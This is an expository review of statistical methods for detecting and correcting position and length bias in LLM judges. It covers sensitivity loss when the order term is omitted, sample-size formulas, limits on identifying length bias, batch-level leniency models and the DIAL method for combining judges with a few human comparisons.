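Some rankings combine several judges and estimate a *sensitivity* for each, which measures how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. The evaluator then gives less sensitive judges less influence or drops them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that leaving out the position term makes a biased judge look less sensitive than it is, even if the judge sees every pair in both orders.

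Let D be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good outputs, minus the chance that it picks the second. For close pairs, leaving the order-effect term k out of the model multiplies the judge's estimated sensitivity by about 1 − D². If a judge picks the first of two equally good outputs 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

Liu and colleagues tested this formula on real judges. They estimated each judge's k on one set of prompts, then estimated the judge's sensitivity on other prompts, with and without the position term. For the 15 judges where they could compare the two estimates, leaving out the term lowered estimated sensitivity by close to the amount the formula predicts. Llama-4-Scout's estimate was 0.36 without the term and 0.67 with it. Including the term also changed which three judges had the lowest estimated sensitivity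 on three of four datasets.

A position term cannot recover information that a judge's verdicts don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments, and its estimated sensitivity in the test was zero even with the term. A less extreme judge is still usable but needs more comparisons. If it picks the first of two equal outputs 95% of the time, estimating a small gap in quality takes about five times as many comparisons as with an unbiased judge.

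### Position terms for real judges

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a position term, k, to verdicts from MT-Bench. The average k was −0.165, which gives the first of two equally good answers about a 46% chance of winning. The paper prints the 95% interval as −0.253 to +0.076, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because −0.165 is the midpoint only if the upper limit is −0.076. With that correction, the interval would exclude zero.

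The order of the answers was also uneven. Answers from claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while those from llama-13b mostly appeared first, so a bias towards the second answer would have helped claude-v1. This may explain why, in *OSCAR*, claude-v1 topped the MT-Bench ranking without a position term, but GPT-4 topped it when the term was added. The corrected ranking matched the one from human votes.

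Evaluators cannot safely reuse a k estimated on another task. *BayesJudge* estimates a k of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries of news articles, a very strong preference for the second summary. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates +0.05 for the same model on short factual answers, which is almost no preference. For GPT-4o-mini, the two estimates are closer, at −0.57 and −0.84.

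### How many judgments it takes

An evaluator may first want to know whether there is an order effect at all. Suppose an output wins p of its comparisons on average, and its win rate changes by d when it moves from one slot to the other. With separate judgments in each order, the number needed per order is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a 5-point shift around a win rate of 50%, n is about 1,570, or 3,140 judgments in total.

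The number of judgments needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. A shift of 16.6 points, which GPT-5.4's lean toward one position on MT-Bench implies, requires about 140 judgments per order, while a shift of 2.19 points, the average in Gallup's telephone experiments, requires about 8,200.

A model judge can need fewer judgments because it can see the same pairs in both orders, which removes differences between the pairs. If f is the flip rate, the number of pairs needed is about

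n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − d²) / d²

For a 5-point shift and a flip rate of 20%, the required sample is 620 pairs, or 1,240 judgments. At a flip rate of 50%, judging the same pairs in both orders has almost no advantage.

Both formulas assume that the evaluator keeps collecting new pairs, because repeats of the same pair provide much less evidence. Cai and colleagues allow for this by grouping all of a judge's verdicts on the same two models when calculating the uncertainty. They can then test whether a judge's k is zero, or whether two judges have the same k.

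### What comparisons cannot separate

To estimate k, the evaluator has to vary the order. Showing the same pairs in both orders is enough, but Cai and colleagues prove that it is not always necessary. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and sees the first-named output first each time. Adding the log-odds of the three comparisons cancels the quality scores and leaves 3k.

Some designs make k impossible to estimate. If a leaderboard compares every model with one baseline and always shows the baseline first, a good baseline and a bias towards the first slot have the same effect on the verdicts. Raising k by one point and lowering the baseline's quality by one point changes none of the statistical model's predictions.

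No ordinary design can separate a preference for a fixed feature, such as length, from a real difference in quality. Suppose a long answer beats a short one with log-odds of 1, after removing the effect of position. The long answer may be better by 1 with no length bias, the two may be equally good with a length bias of 1, or the long answer may be worse by 1 with a length bias of 2. Swapping the order cannot distinguish these cases, because the long answer stays long in either slot.

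Xu and colleagues prove that more comparisons do not help separate length bias from answer quality. An evaluator can add any number to the quality of every long answer and subtract it from the length bias without changing any prediction. They checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts by changing the length bias and refitting the quality scores. The model fitted exactly as well every time, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

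Software will still produce an estimate of length bias if the evaluator adds a penalty on large values. Adding the penalty amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated, and the estimate follows from that assumption.

The assumption can be useful when it is true. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them, regardless of quality. They then had 15 judges compare every pair in both orders, and counted how many of the five best answers each ranking put in its top five. The table shows seven of the judges, with and without terms for length and position:

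| Judge | k | Best answers found, no terms | Best answers found, with terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.08 | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 100% | 100% |

Every pair appeared in both orders, so position bias alone did not ruin these rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two equal answers about 80% of the time, but it still found all five of the best answers. Xu and colleagues tested it on only one set, however. The weaker judges' main problem was elaboration, which balancing the order does not fix. For the five judges with the most to gain, combining both orders by majority vote left the average unchanged at 61%.

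On real summaries, correcting for length lowered the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%. People also gave longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed differences in score that reflected real quality along with the bias.

Leaderboards that rank models can estimate a length effect, because each model has one quality score but writes answers of different lengths. Katoch and colleagues include such an effect in their analysis. Estimating it requires a different assumption, that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If a model writes more when it knows more about a subject, the estimated length effect will include some of the model's quality.

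### Trusted labels and rewritten answers

One of the two workarounds Xu and colleagues offer is to collect a few verdicts from people or a stronger judge, and to correct for length only if the corrected scores agree with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

They tested the rule on 60 sets of answers, choosing the trusted verdicts at random 100 times for each set. With five trusted verdicts, the rule wrongly switched on the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, but 60 sets are too few to rule out errors in up to 6% of sets.

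The rule is cautious, so it also misses many useful corrections. With 40 trusted verdicts, it applied the correction only 59% of the time in the sets where length was misleading. That raised the share of best answers found in those sets to 76%, compared with 85% when the correction was always applied.

The other way is to write a short and a long version of the same content and have the judge compare them. The two versions have the same quality, so their quality scores cancel, leaving only the length bias and k. Showing the versions in both orders then separates the length bias from k. With 40 pieces of content, Xu and colleagues could estimate the length bias from the verdicts alone, which they could not do when they gave each version its own quality score.

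This method works only if the extra words add nothing. If a longer explanation helps readers, treating the two versions as equally good counts a reasonable preference as bias. The method also works better for features that an evaluator can vary without changing the content, such as formatting, than for features like originality.

### Batches and comparisons between groups

Li and Ding extend the same approach to a judge that accepts or rejects many items in one prompt:

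log-odds of acceptance = item's quality + effect of recent verdicts + effect of being first + judge's leniency in that batch

The last term matters because the same judge can be much stricter in one batch than in another. If GPT-5.4-mini were one standard deviation stricter than its average in a batch, an item's chance of acceptance would fall from 50% to about 25%.

Li and Ding checked the model by fitting it to 200 batches per judge and using it to predict how often acceptances and rejections would follow each other in 100 new batches. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, about as many as expected.

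The model also helps with the problem described earlier, in which two groups of items have the same average quality but different acceptance rates because quality varies more in one group. In Li and Ding's simulations, a standard significance test on the acceptance rates wrongly found a difference in average quality 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. The error became more common with more data because random variation shrank while the gap in acceptance rates remained. A test based on the fitted model had a false-positive rate of 3.8% to 5.5% throughout. When the groups did differ in average quality and had equal spread, the two tests detected the difference about equally often.

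The fitted model also worked when it was somewhat wrong, if there was enough data. Li and Ding simulated a judge influenced by its last three verdicts and fitted a model that included only the last one. The table shows how often each method wrongly reported a difference:

| Batches | Average acceptance rates | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 60 | 38.0% | 10.5% |
| 90 | 51.0% | 6.0% |
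| 120 | 66.5% | 6.5% |
| 150 | 70.5% | 5.5% |

With 30 batches, the fitted model was hardly better than the averages. In this test, Li and Ding estimated its uncertainty by resampling whole batches, which is unreliable when there are so few.

They also applied both methods to a real question: which of two statistical techniques finds more meaningful links between technical terms. Human evaluators had earlier favoured the newer technique. Three judges labelled the 30 links that only one of the techniques had found, in 160 batches each:

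| Judge | Average acceptance rates | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Favour the newer technique | Favours the newer technique |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No significant difference | Favours the newer technique |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favour the older technique | No significant difference |

The human evaluation is weaker evidence than the simulations because it comes from the paper that introduced the newer technique, which Li helped develop. Many links also received the same verdict in every batch, so the fitted model needed a penalty to keep their scores finite, and its results could depend on that penalty.

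Pairwise comparisons have the same problem if an evaluator averages win rates across groups of outputs and treats the result as average quality. Li and Ding note that Arena avoids this problem by fitting a Bradley–Terry model instead.

### Adding a few human comparisons

DIAL, a method from Cai and colleagues, corrects several judges' comparisons for the effect of position, then uses a small number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to people's preferences.

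DIAL first gives each judge its own k and its own quality scores for the models it compares. It then combines the judges' scores into a consensus, allowing some judges to respond more strongly to quality than others. The last step uses human comparisons. In the simpler version, they set only the size of the gaps in the consensus, so they cannot reorder individual models. In the adaptive version, they can also change the consensus itself. DIAL sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each setting would predict a human verdict left out of the data.

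Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on three sets of human preferences, with over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. In one test, they took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept nearly all of their verdicts in one order only. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences. Adding artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time made it worse still, and also worsened the predictions of a version of DIAL without position terms. The full version of DIAL remained stable.

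DIAL needs fewer human comparisons because the judges have already supplied most of the ranking. On Arena data with 20 models, human verdicts alone did not always produce finite scores until there were 800. DIAL agreed well with the human ranking on separate test data even with fewer. However, a simpler method that used the same position-corrected consensus did almost as well as adaptive DIAL wherever Cai and colleagues could compare them, so most of the gain with plentiful judge data seems to come from the corrected judges. The adaptive step helped more when there were few judge verdicts and the consensus was less accurate.

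The consensus can also be wrong for some users. When Cai and colleagues looked at Arena's non-English prompts separately, a consensus built from all the prompts failed a statistical test of whether it matched human preferences, while one built only from the non-English prompts passed. A few human comparisons from mostly English conversations might not have revealed the problem.

### When the position effect varies

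A single k assumes that a judge favours the same slot by the same amount on every pair. Earlier results contradict this. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favours different slots on different tasks. Conditional order effects cause a similar problem in surveys.

Suppose a judge has a k of +1.5 on code and −1.5 on poems, and an evaluation contains equal numbers of each. A single k fitted to both is zero, so the correction does nothing. But an output that is better by 0.4 wins 87% of the time in the slot the judge favours and 25% in the other. If one system's outputs come first for code and second for poems, that system gains a large advantage that the correction does not remove.

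The simplest test is to fit a separate k for each task and check whether the values differ by more than chance would explain. This works only if the evaluator has guessed what the bias depends on. The earlier test, which repeats verdicts in both orders and compares disagreement between orders with disagreement within the same order, is more general. In the example with code and poems, the difference is about 38 percentage points for a pair with a gap of 0.4. The fitted k of zero predicts no difference, so a difference that large would show that the single k is wrong.

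The order effect may also depend on the outputs themselves. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the model that gives each item one score for when it comes first and another for when it comes second, much as a football team could be rated separately for home and away games. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) instead describes a model in which the order effect depends on how strong the items are.

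To check whether the extra scores are necessary, an evaluator can fit both versions and compare how well they explain the verdicts. With 20 models, the larger version has 19 more free parameters than the version with a single k, so the evaluator should reject the simpler version only if twice the improvement in log-likelihood exceeds about 30. A small study may lack the data to detect the difference, so a result below that threshold is weak evidence that one k is enough.

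Some variation in k does little harm. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose k varied randomly from pair to pair around a fixed average, but still fitted one k per judge. Adaptive DIAL's agreement with the true ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93 as the standard deviation of k rose from 0 to 1, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Human comparisons alone scored 0.89. The simulated variation was unrelated to which model was better, so much of it averaged out.

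Variation that favours particular models is harder to handle. Suppose coming first raises model A's log-odds by 2 but does nothing for model B, and the two are otherwise equal. A wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, so it wins 69% overall even if each order is used equally often. The evaluator has to decide whether A's gain from coming first is part of its quality or a bias to remove, because the verdicts are the same either way.
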